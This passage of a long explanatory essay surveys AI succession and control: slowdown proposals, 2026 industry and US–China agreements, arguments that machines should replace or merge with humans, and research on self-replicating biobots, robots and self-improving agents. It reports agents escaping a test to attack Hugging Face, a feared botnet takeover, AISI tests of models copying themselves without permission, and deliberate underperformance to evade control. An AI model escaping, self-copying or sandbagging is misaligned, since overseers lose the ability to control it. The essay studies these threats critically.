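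Bostrom also suggests two smaller precautions. A singleton could put off settling space until it was sure that the settlers and their descendants would keep its basic laws. An upload that wanted to alter its own mind could first give a trusted friend, or an unaltered copy of itself, the power to reverse the change.

The long reflection doesn't avoid the problem of competition. If most of the world agreed to spend a century thinking, a country that spent the century building machines would gain a large advantage, so somebody would have to stop it. There is also no obvious way to tell when people have reflected enough, and people who liked things as they were would have a reason to prolong the reflection.

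Limits on particular AI systems would be much narrower. Rana and Singh, like Müller's group, want to require human approval for any system that copies itself or rents its own computers. A law could also limit how far AI systems may design their successors without people checking the results. Such rules would be easier to accept because companies could compete freely in everything else. But they would do little about gradual disempowerment, since a company could still replace its entire staff with AI systems that never copied or improved themselves.

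Governments or companies could also negotiate a slowdown. A strict version would ban building superintelligent AI until it could be done safely. Inspectors would have to enter data centres, which might expose commercial or military secrets, and the countries that are ahead would give up some of their lead. A mild version would only give safety researchers more time.

How useful a slowdown would be depends partly on when it happens. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks that today's models are good enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

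| Future | Who decides | What stops competition | What people could reverse | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled machine evolution | Nobody; whatever copies itself fastest spreads | Only a shortage of resources | Very little, once machines can spread without help | People lose control, and perhaps everything they value |
| Singleton that taxes and subsidises | One power at the highest level | Taxes, subsidies and some bans, with no outside rival to undercut them | Particular policies, if the singleton is willing | A permanent tyranny |
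| Long reflection | Ideally everyone, after a long debate | A worldwide agreement to delay irreversible steps | Nearly everything | Somebody acts early, or the debate never ends |
| Limits on self-copying and self-improving systems | Regulators, and the people who approve each system | Approval rules, which leave other competition alone | The approval of any system that hasn't escaped | A system escapes, or people lose influence through permitted uses |
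| Negotiated slowdown | The leading governments or companies | Agreed speed limits and inspections | The agreement itself, and decisions not yet handed to machines | Somebody cheats, or everybody wastes the time |

All four controlled futures would require rivals to accept limits that each could gain by breaking. In 2026, both AI companies and governments tried to agree on some such limits.

### What AI companies agreed to in 2026

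The year began with evidence that a careful company may not be able to hold back alone. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* explains that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires extra safeguards as the company's models reach certain levels of ability and risk. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the safeguards weren't adequate, whatever competitors did. In February Anthropic dropped that pledge, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Bostrom predicted that a local power that expected to fall behind would abandon its restraint early, and this is a fairly clear example.

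By September Amodei wanted companies to slow down together, an idea he called "pacing the frontier", which was also the title of a public letter in July. One reason was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Boudry expects security companies to cope with such programs. Amodei's forecast is far more pessimistic, but he presents it as a worry and doesn't give a calculation.

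Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading AI company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like that of employees. They would check whether it kept its safety promises and would report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to check compliance.

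Anthropic committed itself to the first step, admitting evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. Evaluators make later agreements easier to trust, because a company is more likely to keep to a speed limit if it believes that somebody is checking its rivals. Banks already work with government supervisors in their offices. But a company can admit evaluators and still develop AI at full speed, so this was the easiest step for Anthropic to take alone.

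The second step has a legal problem. If a country's largest bakers agreed to bake less bread, the authorities would treat them as a cartel. Amodei accepts that, for reasons like this, some useful kinds of coordination between AI companies would need government support.

Amodei's rivals voiced support. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed about pacing and promised to let evaluators in too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but according to Outlook India he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new abilities from the public. Withholding them would leave both of Amodei's worries largely in place, because AI systems help build their successors inside the companies, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test, not from a product that customers were using.

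Money was also at stake. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had confidentially submitted draft papers for a possible public share sale, and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its development. A company near the front might like a slowdown that preserved its position. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without giving up their commercial advantage. This doesn't make him wrong about the danger, but it gives companies behind Anthropic a reason to be suspicious.

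On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The accord shows that competing companies will accept some inspection when the president asks, but not that they will accept a limit on how fast they develop AI.

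In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) reports that evaluators have started work at Anthropic and asks for legislation. The law he outlines would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also pace AI development and set speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their successors without people. The speed limits come closest to the subject of Hoshor's forecast, since they would stop machines from taking over their own design.

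Amodei still thinks a complete pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That kind of promise is harder to rely on after February, because the company has shown that it will rewrite a promise when competitors make it hard to keep. This also strengthens Amodei's case for legislation, because a company can't drop a law when it falls behind.

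### What governments agreed to in 2026

Governments have been less willing than the companies to accept a slowdown. In the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". In China, the state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep an American monopoly.

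The Chinese complaint has some basis. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei wants to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China and insists that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies. To Beijing, this looks like an offer to stay in second place. American leaders, in turn, worry that China would use any slowdown to catch up. An agreement would have to make both governments feel safer than they would if they kept racing, and nobody has yet said what it would contain.

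The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, after Trump met Xi Jinping at the White House in September, the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) covers a speech on 10 November in which the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the plans. He said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents.

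A warning channel between the two countries could be very useful if a self-copying program escaped, because both would have more time to respond, but it wouldn't restrict what either one builds. Modest agreements do sometimes lead to larger ones. Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline in 1963 and agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972. Limits on AI would be much harder to verify, though. Satellites could count missile silos, but inspectors outside a data centre couldn't easily tell whether it was running a customer service chatbot or designing a better AI model.

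Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific countries. Trump told the leaders there that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Such regulation would presumably include a singleton of any kind. That same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the two presidents holding hands and hugging briefly, but no settlement of the dispute over chips.

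China's position is also hard to reconcile with strict control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency, which said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Yet Xi has promoted open-source AI and proposed that the BRICS countries share it. Sharing it would help poorer countries that can't afford American systems, but it would also add to the freely published models that worry Müller's group.

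The most specific result from Shenzhen concerned weapons. In an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. He gave two versions of the agreement, one requiring people to be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and the other requiring that no major military operation begin without "a human being involved". The first would cover a drone choosing its target, but the second might not. Even the first could leave people with little control, because an officer with thirty seconds to approve a plan he didn't understand would still count as involved.

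## The case for accepting machine successors or merging with them

Some writers expect control to pass to machines but deny that this would be a loss, either because the machines would be humanity's rightful heirs or because people could merge with them and share in whatever they became.

### Machines as children and heirs

The roboticist Hans Moravec, who called machines our children, described in some detail how they might take over. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) expected robots to reason as well as people by about 2040 and then to design their own successors. In his view, humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or, if one prefers, turned itself into something new. His optimism depends on assuming that thinking is the most valuable thing about humanity, that machines can carry it on, and that parents should be glad when their children surpass them.

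He expects the machines to support humans rather than drive them out. Robot companies would do all the work, and human voters would tax them and live on the money. He suggests that the United States could bring this about by gradually lowering the retirement age "towards birth". Robots would have no vote, and he has few qualms about keeping them in bondage, because engineers could build them to enjoy it. Away from Earth, machines would escape human laws and redesign themselves as they liked.

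This arrangement would be comfortable, but Moravec gives a reason to doubt it would last. He expects companies to study their customers so closely that they can steer them "like adults redirecting toddlers". Those customers are also the voters who are supposed to control the companies.

The British scientist James Lovelock was willing to accept a much worse outcome for people. He was best known for the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things help keep Earth habitable. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicted that electronic beings he called cyborgs would design themselves and would be to us what animals are to plants. Powell reports in *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* that Lovelock expected cyborgs to help cool the planet at first, since neither they nor we could tolerate temperatures much above 50°C. Later they might replace plants with electronic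 equivalents. Oxygen levels would then fall, and organic life would probably die.

Lovelock was cheerful about machines replacing people because he thought people would have handed on "the gift of knowing". He assumed that understanding the universe is the best thing humans do and that machines will do it better. Even if both are true, that's an odd reason to accept extinction. People can pass on what they know without dying out, and they may care about their gardens and grandchildren as well as about physics.

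### Why succession might be inevitable, normal or right

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped to found reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error. Sutton, in *The future of AI*, suggests viewing AI as "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and greeting it with courage and pride. He explained why he thinks succession is inevitable in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. His argument has four premises:

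1. No government or other body speaks for humanity as a whole or can decide how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop when machines are as intelligent as people.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Governments failed to agree on any limit to AI development in 2026, which gives the first premise some support. The fourth is weaker, since Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that intelligence alone doesn't bring power. Sutton would say that a large enough difference in intelligence does, as it did between people and chimpanzees. But even if all four premises are true, they show only that succession will happen, which is no reason to stop trying to delay it.

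Sutton also doubts that people have much control to lose. Daniel Faggella interviewed him for a podcast series on "worthy successors", in an episode titled *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. But people have made and reversed some very large decisions that no other species could overrule, such as the decision to fill refrigerators with chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. They could lose that power, even though nobody has ever run the whole world.

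He wants people to plan for succession instead of resisting it. It's hard to see who would carry out the plan, since he opposes "centralized control based on fear/safety" and his first premise is that nobody could decide for everyone.

The economist Robin Hanson argues that losing control to one's descendants is normal. Every generation has done so, and many would have been shocked by the results. A devout farmer of 1700 would be appalled by modern Amsterdam, but hardly anyone thinks he should have had the power to prevent it. Hanson regards AI systems as descendants too, because people make them and fill them with human culture. On this view, people who fear AI mostly fear a future that AI would only bring sooner.

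Children inherit more than culture, though. The farmer and the Amsterdammer both get hungry, fall in love and would grieve if their children died. A machine might share none of this. Hanson can reply that after enough centuries of gene editing and uploading, our biological descendants might not share it either. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks human values would be safe if nobody built AI, but it doesn't show that losing them would be fine in either case.

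*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, goes further and argues that people may have a duty to be replaced. Shiller starts from the premise that if we can give future generations a much better world through a fairly small sacrifice, we have a strong moral reason to do it. He adds that we may soon be able to create artificial beings with any traits we choose, so we could give them much better lives than ours. He concludes that we should engineer our own extinction so that these beings can have the planet's resources.

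Unlike Sutton's argument, Shiller's would apply even if people could easily keep control. But it depends on people and their successors competing for the same resources. If the successors could live just as well on sunlight and asteroids, as Moravec expects many machines to do, there would be room for both. Shiller could reply that any planet with people on it could hold happier beings instead, but that would also be a reason to replace each generation of machines as soon as someone designed a happier one.

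### Whether the winners would be worth having

Success at being copied is not evidence of worth, as Drexler pointed out about the tiny self-copying devices he described. Anyone who expects machines to win and approves of that outcome must therefore give some other reason for approving.

Moravec offers the best reason, which is that decency might help machines outcompete others. He imagines long-lived, superintelligent beings that remember how billions of others have behaved. An honest machine could trade and form alliances with almost anyone, while a cheat would soon run out of partners.

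People do behave better when they expect to meet again, so this is plausible, but a good reputation is useful only among beings that have something to offer one another. A farmer can have a good reputation among other farmers and still slaughter pigs, because the pigs don't trade with anyone. Moravec also writes that "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter" in space, because no machine can foresee all the results of redesigning itself. Decent behavior would then last only where it helped machines survive.

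The successors Shiller proposes avoid part of this problem, because people would design them to have good lives instead of leaving the outcome to competition. The designers would still have to prevent less happy but more efficient competitors from displacing these successors, which is the same difficulty that led Bostrom to propose a singleton.

### A rich world with nobody in it

Consciousness means having experiences, such as feeling cold. A thermostat responds to cold but presumably doesn't feel it. If machine successors also had no experiences, they might build cities, prove theorems and trade with one another without anyone enjoying any of it. Bostrom's mindless outsourcers are one way this could happen.

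Shiller's argument would fail in such a world, because it depends on the successors having good lives. Lovelock's would also have a problem, because machines could hold a great deal of information without knowing anything, as a library does. Some philosophers think that beauty or complexity has value even if no one experiences it, but few would think it worth replacing everyone alive to get more of it. In Powell's article, the astrobiologist David Grinspoon objects that "we don't know how brains work or what consciousness is", so predictions like Lovelock's rest on untested assumptions.

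Many philosophers reply that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. Suppose a surgeon replaces one of your brain cells with an electronic part that does exactly the same job, then another, until none of the original cells is left. You would behave as before at every step and say you felt the same. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that your experience is unlikely to fade while you keep insisting that nothing has changed. If he is right, a machine could be conscious.

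This thought experiment is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that only living cells can support consciousness. It is much less reassuring about the machines that people are likely to build, because it copies a human brain cell by cell, while engineers and competition would favour whatever design worked best. Such a design may think very well without having experiences.

A supporter of replacement could accept this doubt and gamble. Give a future with people in it a value of 1, and let V be the value of a machine future if the machines are conscious. If they aren't, count their future as worth nothing. When p is the probability that they are conscious, replacement has the higher expected value if

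p × V > 1

If the machine future would be 10 times as good, its probability has to be more than 10 per cent. If it would be 1,000 times as good, a probability of 1 in 500 is enough. Someone who values machine happiness highly enough can therefore justify an enormous risk that no one will be left to experience any happiness.

The calculation leaves out the option of waiting. Lovelock thought the age of cyborgs might last a billion years. Spending a thousand years finding out whether machines are conscious would use up one millionth of that time, a very small loss for avoiding the mistake. So even someone who accepts Shiller's ethics has good reason to postpone replacement until we know. Getting everyone to wait is harder, since a company can sell useful machines without knowing whether they feel anything.

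### The claims of people alive now

The people machines would replace might also object. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2024) mentions people who think the planet would be better off with intelligent AI systems and no humans. He disagrees and says "we could take a vote on that", and most people would presumably vote with him.

The vote matters, even though a majority can be wrong, because the people voting already exist and have claims of their own. A surgeon may not kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. Shiller's imagined beings have a weaker claim than those five patients, since they don't exist and nobody wrongs them by not creating them.

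The best reply is that succession doesn't require killing anyone. People could live out their lives in comfort and have fewer and fewer children, until only machines were left. Most of us also think that people who don't exist yet matter, which is why we mind leaving them a ruined climate. If a better world for them is worth some sacrifice, it isn't obvious why it should matter whether they are made of silicon.

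That reply answers the charge of murder, but it understates the sacrifice. Many people dearly want children, and care about what will happen to their language, religion or village after they die. They might also refuse to cooperate. If 99 per cent of people agreed to have no children and the rest had families as large as the Hutterites', the human population would shrink for a while and then grow again. A peaceful extinction would therefore need almost everyone's consent, and an extinction without consent would need force, which the gentle version was supposed to avoid.

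### How people and AI could become one individual

Merging with machines looks like a way to have machine successors without losing people. In *After The Human*, an essay adapted from his forthcoming book, the religion scholar Mark C. Taylor argues that whatever follows humanity will come from an ever closer partnership between people and technology. His own life depends on a device on his belt that uses AI to treat his diabetes. He thinks medical treatments tend to become enhancements, and he calls human control of natural and social processes an illusion.

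The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey asks what would make a person and a machine into a single thing, since wearing a device doesn't do so any more than wearing glasses does. His paper *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* applies the usual conditions for selection to a pair made up of one person and one AI system. The pairs would have to differ, produce new pairs, and pass on what made them successful. People already reproduce, and the AI system only needs somebody to copy it.

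Rainey imagines a law that requires everyone to have an AI device and copy its contents to a new one for each child. A girl would then inherit both her mother's genes and an assistant that had spent thirty years learning from her mother. If some pairs of person and AI did better than others and had more children, selection would act on the pair. He notes that parents already hand down phones, apps and subscriptions, although they mostly do it to save money.

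Rainey calls such an outside arrangement a scaffold. He illustrates it with an experiment in which his colleagues put equal numbers of red and green fluorescent bacteria into 60 small wells, so that each well looked yellow. Every two days they discarded half of the wells and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they chose the wells at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over by round 35. When they kept the yellowest wells, both colours survived. This rule made the two colours succeed or fail together, even though the bacteria had no tendency to cooperate.

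Rainey expects that, with enough selection, partners will evolve ways of staying together without the rule. Computer models support this, but the experiment was too short to test it. For people, it might take a very long time. The experiment's 35 rounds lasted 70 days, while 35 human generations would last about a thousand years, and few laws have stayed in force that long. Rainey thinks AI could speed this up because, unlike a hammer, it learns from its user and responds at once.

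Inheritance has a more immediate problem. If the company that makes the assistant updates every copy each month, the girl's assistant will soon have more in common with her neighbour's than with the one her mother used. The pair would then have little of its own to pass on. Rainey also worries that governments or religious groups might alter what parents hand down so that children grow up serving the group's goals.

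In a later paper, *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) describes a route through business that could be much faster. Companies compete but don't normally reproduce. If an AI system contained a company's routines, training methods and ways of making decisions, the owners could copy the system to another town, where it would recruit new staff and run a very similar company. A burger chain could have several generations of branches in a year. Rainey expects such companies to hire and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI system's routines.

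The two versions differ in whether they pass on human traits. The family passes on human genes as well as a machine's contents, so selection acts on both. The burger chain passes on only the AI system and finds new people locally. A cook with a talent for sauces might make her branch succeed, but the next branch wouldn't inherit her talent.

### Why partners lose their independence

Nearly all animals and plants depend on mitochondria, the small structures that supply most of a cell's energy. Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria. According to *Mitochondria and Epigenetic Regulation*, another microbe engulfed one of these bacteria some two billion years ago without digesting it. The bacterium's descendants then lost many of their genes or transferred them to the host. Human mitochondria carry instructions for just 13 proteins, whereas a free-living bacterium usually carries instructions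 for thousands.

One reason is that a partner can stop doing for itself what the other does for it. If the host supplies a nutrient, a bacterium that loses the gene for making it is no worse off, and may save energy. After enough such losses, it can't live without the host. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* describes this inability to live alone as typical of units that depend on each other for essential functions.

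The other reason is conflict. A mitochondrion that multiplied as fast as it could would harm the cell, and cells full of such mitochondria would leave fewer descendants. Selection among cells therefore favours arrangements that restrain mitochondria. Most animals inherit mitochondria only from their mothers, which prevents two sets from competing inside the same cell. For the same reason, Rainey thinks inheriting an AI device from one parent would work better than inheriting from both.

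In 2025 Rainey and the ecologist Michael Hochberg asked which role people would play. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) says that in one possible future people would provide reproduction and energy, while AI would handle the information. In a cell, the nucleus manages information and the mitochondria supply energy, so people would correspond to the mitochondria. Rainey makes this comparison explicitly in his 2026 paper and adds that having invented AI would not protect people.

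He is right that selection doesn't reward inventors. But the example could equally support a more hopeful prediction, because the microbe that engulfed the other gave rise to the nucleus, and its descendants ended up in charge. People look more like that microbe, since they own the buildings, power stations and factories that house AI. Staying in that role would depend on whether they kept making the decisions, and biology can't settle that in advance. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the journal issue that carried Rainey's first paper, calls this line of research more speculative than the others it covers.

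Hochberg says that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because earlier transitions also took away their parts' autonomy and produced more complex and stable organisms. This is the argument from fitness again. Stability is good for the cell, and nobody objects on behalf of the mitochondria because mitochondria, unlike people, don't want anything. However, the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) says both biologists want people to study past transitions to steer this one and keep human agency.

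### Whether merging would keep people in control

People might hope to keep up with AI by merging with it and acquiring its intelligence. Becoming a single unit of selection wouldn't guarantee this. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) notes that many living things evolve as one unit without thinking as one. He describes five levels of integration between people and AI. At the lowest, people can give up the tool without changing how they think. At the highest, the person and the AI system would maintain and revise shared memories over many years, guided by the person's own goals. Shi says that nobody has established a case of the highest level. A person and an AI system might therefore evolve as one unit for a long time before reaching it.

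A person can depend on a machine without losing control to it. Taylor can't safely throw away his diabetes device, but it keeps him alive, which is what he wants. A better test of control is who can change the machine's settings and who can change them back. If the patient and his doctor can, the device is like a useful extra organ. If only the manufacturer can, the manufacturer has some control over the patient, and a brain implant would give it much more.

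Competition makes the test harder to pass. *We're only human after all*, a critique of research on combining people with AI, describes the pressure on people to adopt AI because others who use it will be faster. Suppose an uploaded lawyer must replace a tenth of her remaining human traits, such as her love of long lunches, with more efficient ones each year to keep her clients. After 20 years she has about 12 per cent (0.9^20) of the human traits she began with.

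She agreed to every change, so in one sense she was in control throughout. But the mind that consented in the sixteenth year had already lost about four-fifths of its original traits, and may not have missed them. She could have refused at any point, but she would have lost her clients and perhaps the money to keep herself running. If the traits that survive are the ones clients pay for, market demand shaped what she became more than her own choices did.

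Moravec expects human decency to survive in such minds, because he sees no reason why anyone would choose to become a psychopath. He would still require anyone who wants to go far beyond human limits to give up the vote, police protection, a pension and the right to live on Earth, in exchange for enough money to set up a home in space. Voters might let a copy of that person stay behind if someone first altered its mind so that it preferred staying. In space, a former human who failed to keep up with the neighbours would be "likely to be eaten". Moravec is one of the great enthusiasts for merging, but he doesn't see it as a way for humanity to stay in charge, and his plan is largely designed to protect ordinary people from those who have merged.

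## How far biobots, robots and AI systems already reproduce and redesign themselves

Moravec, Hoshor and Sutton all describe machines that will build and improve themselves without help. Existing machines can do parts of this, and people do the rest. This human contribution matters a great deal for control, because anyone who provides something necessary can withhold it.

### Biobots made from frog cells

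The best-known biobots are xenobots, which take their name from the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*. To make one, a biologist cuts a small piece of tissue from an early frog embryo and leaves the cells in mildly salty water, without changing their genes. Within about five days, the tissue becomes a ball of some 3,000 cells covered in tiny beating hairs called cilia. The cilia make the ball swim, usually in a corkscrew path, for 10 to 14 days, until the cells use up the energy stored in the egg.

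*Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2021) reported that xenobots could make more xenobots. The researchers put 12 xenobots in a dish with about 60,000 loose frog cells. As the xenobots swam, they pushed some of the cells into piles. A pile of at least 50 cells could stick together, grow cilia and start to swim. The researchers then moved these offspring to a new dish with fresh cells, where they made piles of their own. No xenobots formed in dishes that contained only loose cells, so the parents were necessary.

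The xenobots stopped reproducing after one generation of offspring in four of the five trials, and after two in the fifth. The offspring were fewer and smaller with each generation, until they were too small to swim.

The team then used a computer to breed a better shape. The program started with 16 random body shapes and simulated a swarm of each. It counted how many generations each swarm produced, then replaced the worst shapes with altered copies of the best. The most successful shape that the researchers could build was a C, whose mouth collected loose cells. They sculpted C-shaped xenobots by hand and tested them in three trials. The trials averaged three generations, compared with 1.2 for the balls, and the best reached four. A fungus ended one of the other trials early.

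But the C-shaped xenobots had ball-shaped offspring. The improvement lasted for one generation, and the researchers would have had to carve the C shape again to keep it. Selection needs inheritance, so xenobots can't evolve better shapes by themselves, however many copies they make. The evolution in this experiment happened in a computer, under a rule that people chose.

The xenobots also had a lot of help. Their raw material was living cells that could already stick together and grow cilia, so a xenobot only had to push them into a heap. In *Biological Robots* (2022), the xenobots' makers, Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, describe the copying as a fragile process that the experimenter has to tune carefully, and say that xenobots can't yet solve any practical problem.

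Some developmental biologists objected that the simplest xenobots weren't robots, because biologists had known for decades that the embryonic tissue they were made from could swim once cut out. Blackiston accepts this for tissue that nobody has shaped or given a purpose, but argues that the team's other designs are robots because people designed them to do something. A more recent review, *Wetware network-based AI* (2026), attributes xenobots' behaviour to the biology of their cells, not to a designed control system. Engineers can redirect living tissue but are still far from designing it, and the tissue does not design itself.

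Later work showed that biobots don't depend on frogs or embryos. *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* (2023) describes swimming biobots that form from the airway cells of adult human donors, again with unaltered genes. Biobots made from a patient's own cells might one day be useful in medicine. The airway-cell biobots assemble themselves but don't go on to assemble others.

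### Robots and the parts they cannot make

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could, in theory, build a copy of itself from a store of parts. Engineers have since built simple examples. In 2005 a group at Cornell University built a four-cube robot that could stack four more cubes into a second robot in a few minutes. But each cube already contained a motor and a computer chip, and people put the cubes where the robot could reach them.

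Assembling ready-made modules is the last step in making a robot, and probably the easiest. A robot that built a copy of itself from raw materials would need copper for the motors, which would require a mine, a smelter and machines to repair both. It would also need electricity, either from a power station or from solar panels made in another factory. Chips would be the hardest part, because a modern chip plant costs billions of dollars and depends on very pure chemicals and specialised equipment from many other companies. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

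A NASA study in 1980 considered a factory on the Moon that would build copies of itself. The study estimated that the factory might make 90 to 96 per cent of its own parts and materials, while Earth would send the rest, such as electronics and precision bearings. Even with so few imports, the factories would depend on Earth to keep multiplying. Suppose each factory weighs 100 tonnes, needs 4 tonnes of imports, and makes one copy of itself a year. After ten years there would be 1,024 factories, and the 512 built in the tenth year would have needed 2,048 tonnes of parts from Earth. The people who made those parts could have stopped the expansion at any time by withholding them. Čapek's humans kept the recipe for robots in a safe to have the same kind of control. Control over chips would be harder to steal, because a thief who took some would still not know how to make more.

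Recent work has mostly improved the assembly step. In 2025 engineers at Columbia University described robots made of bars that can lengthen, shorten and join at the ends with magnets. Loose bars crawled together to form larger robots, one of which picked up an extra bar and used it as a walking stick. Such robots can grow or replace damaged parts by taking bars from their surroundings or from other robots, but they can't make new bars.

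Two American companies, Figure and Apptronik, said in 2025 that their humanoid robots would help to build more humanoid robots. The Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has used robots to build robots for decades. This saves labour, but the companies still buy their chips and metal from suppliers, and their engineers still decide the design of the next model.

General-purpose robots might eventually change this by taking over the jobs in mines, power stations and chip plants one at a time. No single robot would then have to copy itself, because the economy as a whole would produce new robots, as Butler imagined for machines in *Erewhon*. People would lose control of the supply of parts only when robots could do nearly all of those jobs, including repairs.

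### Whether AI systems can copy themselves

An AI model is a very large computer file, so anyone who has the file can copy it in minutes, without mining any raw materials. Running the copy is harder. To spread without permission, a model would need its own file, a powerful computer to run it on, and a way to keep the computer's owner from noticing.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simplified versions of the skills they would need to copy themselves. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on a set of these tests. By summer 2025, two leading models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The models did better at the early stages than at the later ones, and AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

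One reason is that a real attempt would require several successes in a row. If a model had a 60 per cent chance of success at each of five independent steps, it would complete all five about 8 per cent of the time. That is low, but a model might be able to try again if nobody noticed the first failure.

AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could copy itself in the real world, or that it would try to. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that AISI had found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves.

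These results are more than a year old, and models have improved since. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, cites METR's finding that the model Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure. A model that can sustain a long task would probably do better at the later stages of copying, but the 2025 tests don't show whether it would do well enough to survive on the open internet.

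### An AI agent that rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Boudry and Müller's group interpret differently, shows most clearly how an AI system can redesign itself. It is named after the Gödel machine, an older idea for a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced them with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

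An AI agent that writes software has two main parts. One is a language model, and the other is an ordinary program that gives the model its instructions and its tools, such as a file editor. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes only the second part. It starts with one simple agent and repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
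2. The parent examines its own results on a set of programming problems and proposes an improvement to itself.
3. The parent writes the improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming problems, and then more if it does well.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software projects, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The improvements were ones a sensible programmer might make. For example, the agents learned to edit a few lines instead of replacing the whole file, and to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best.

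Zhang and colleagues also tested whether self-improvement contributed to the gains. In one comparison, the original agent made all the changes, so better agents never modified their successors. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. Some of the progress in the full system therefore came from agents getting better at improving agents. In a second comparison, the system kept only the latest working agent, and a bad change then held back every later agent. The archive avoided this problem, and the winning agent emerged even though two of its ancestors had scored worse than their own parents.

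The changes also helped with other language models. When the researchers switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19 per cent and the evolved one 59.5 per cent.

But the agents never changed the language model that produced most of their reasoning, and they couldn't change the rules for choosing which agents became parents of new ones. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost a lot in fees to the company that supplied the model, so the people running the experiment could have ended it by stopping payment.

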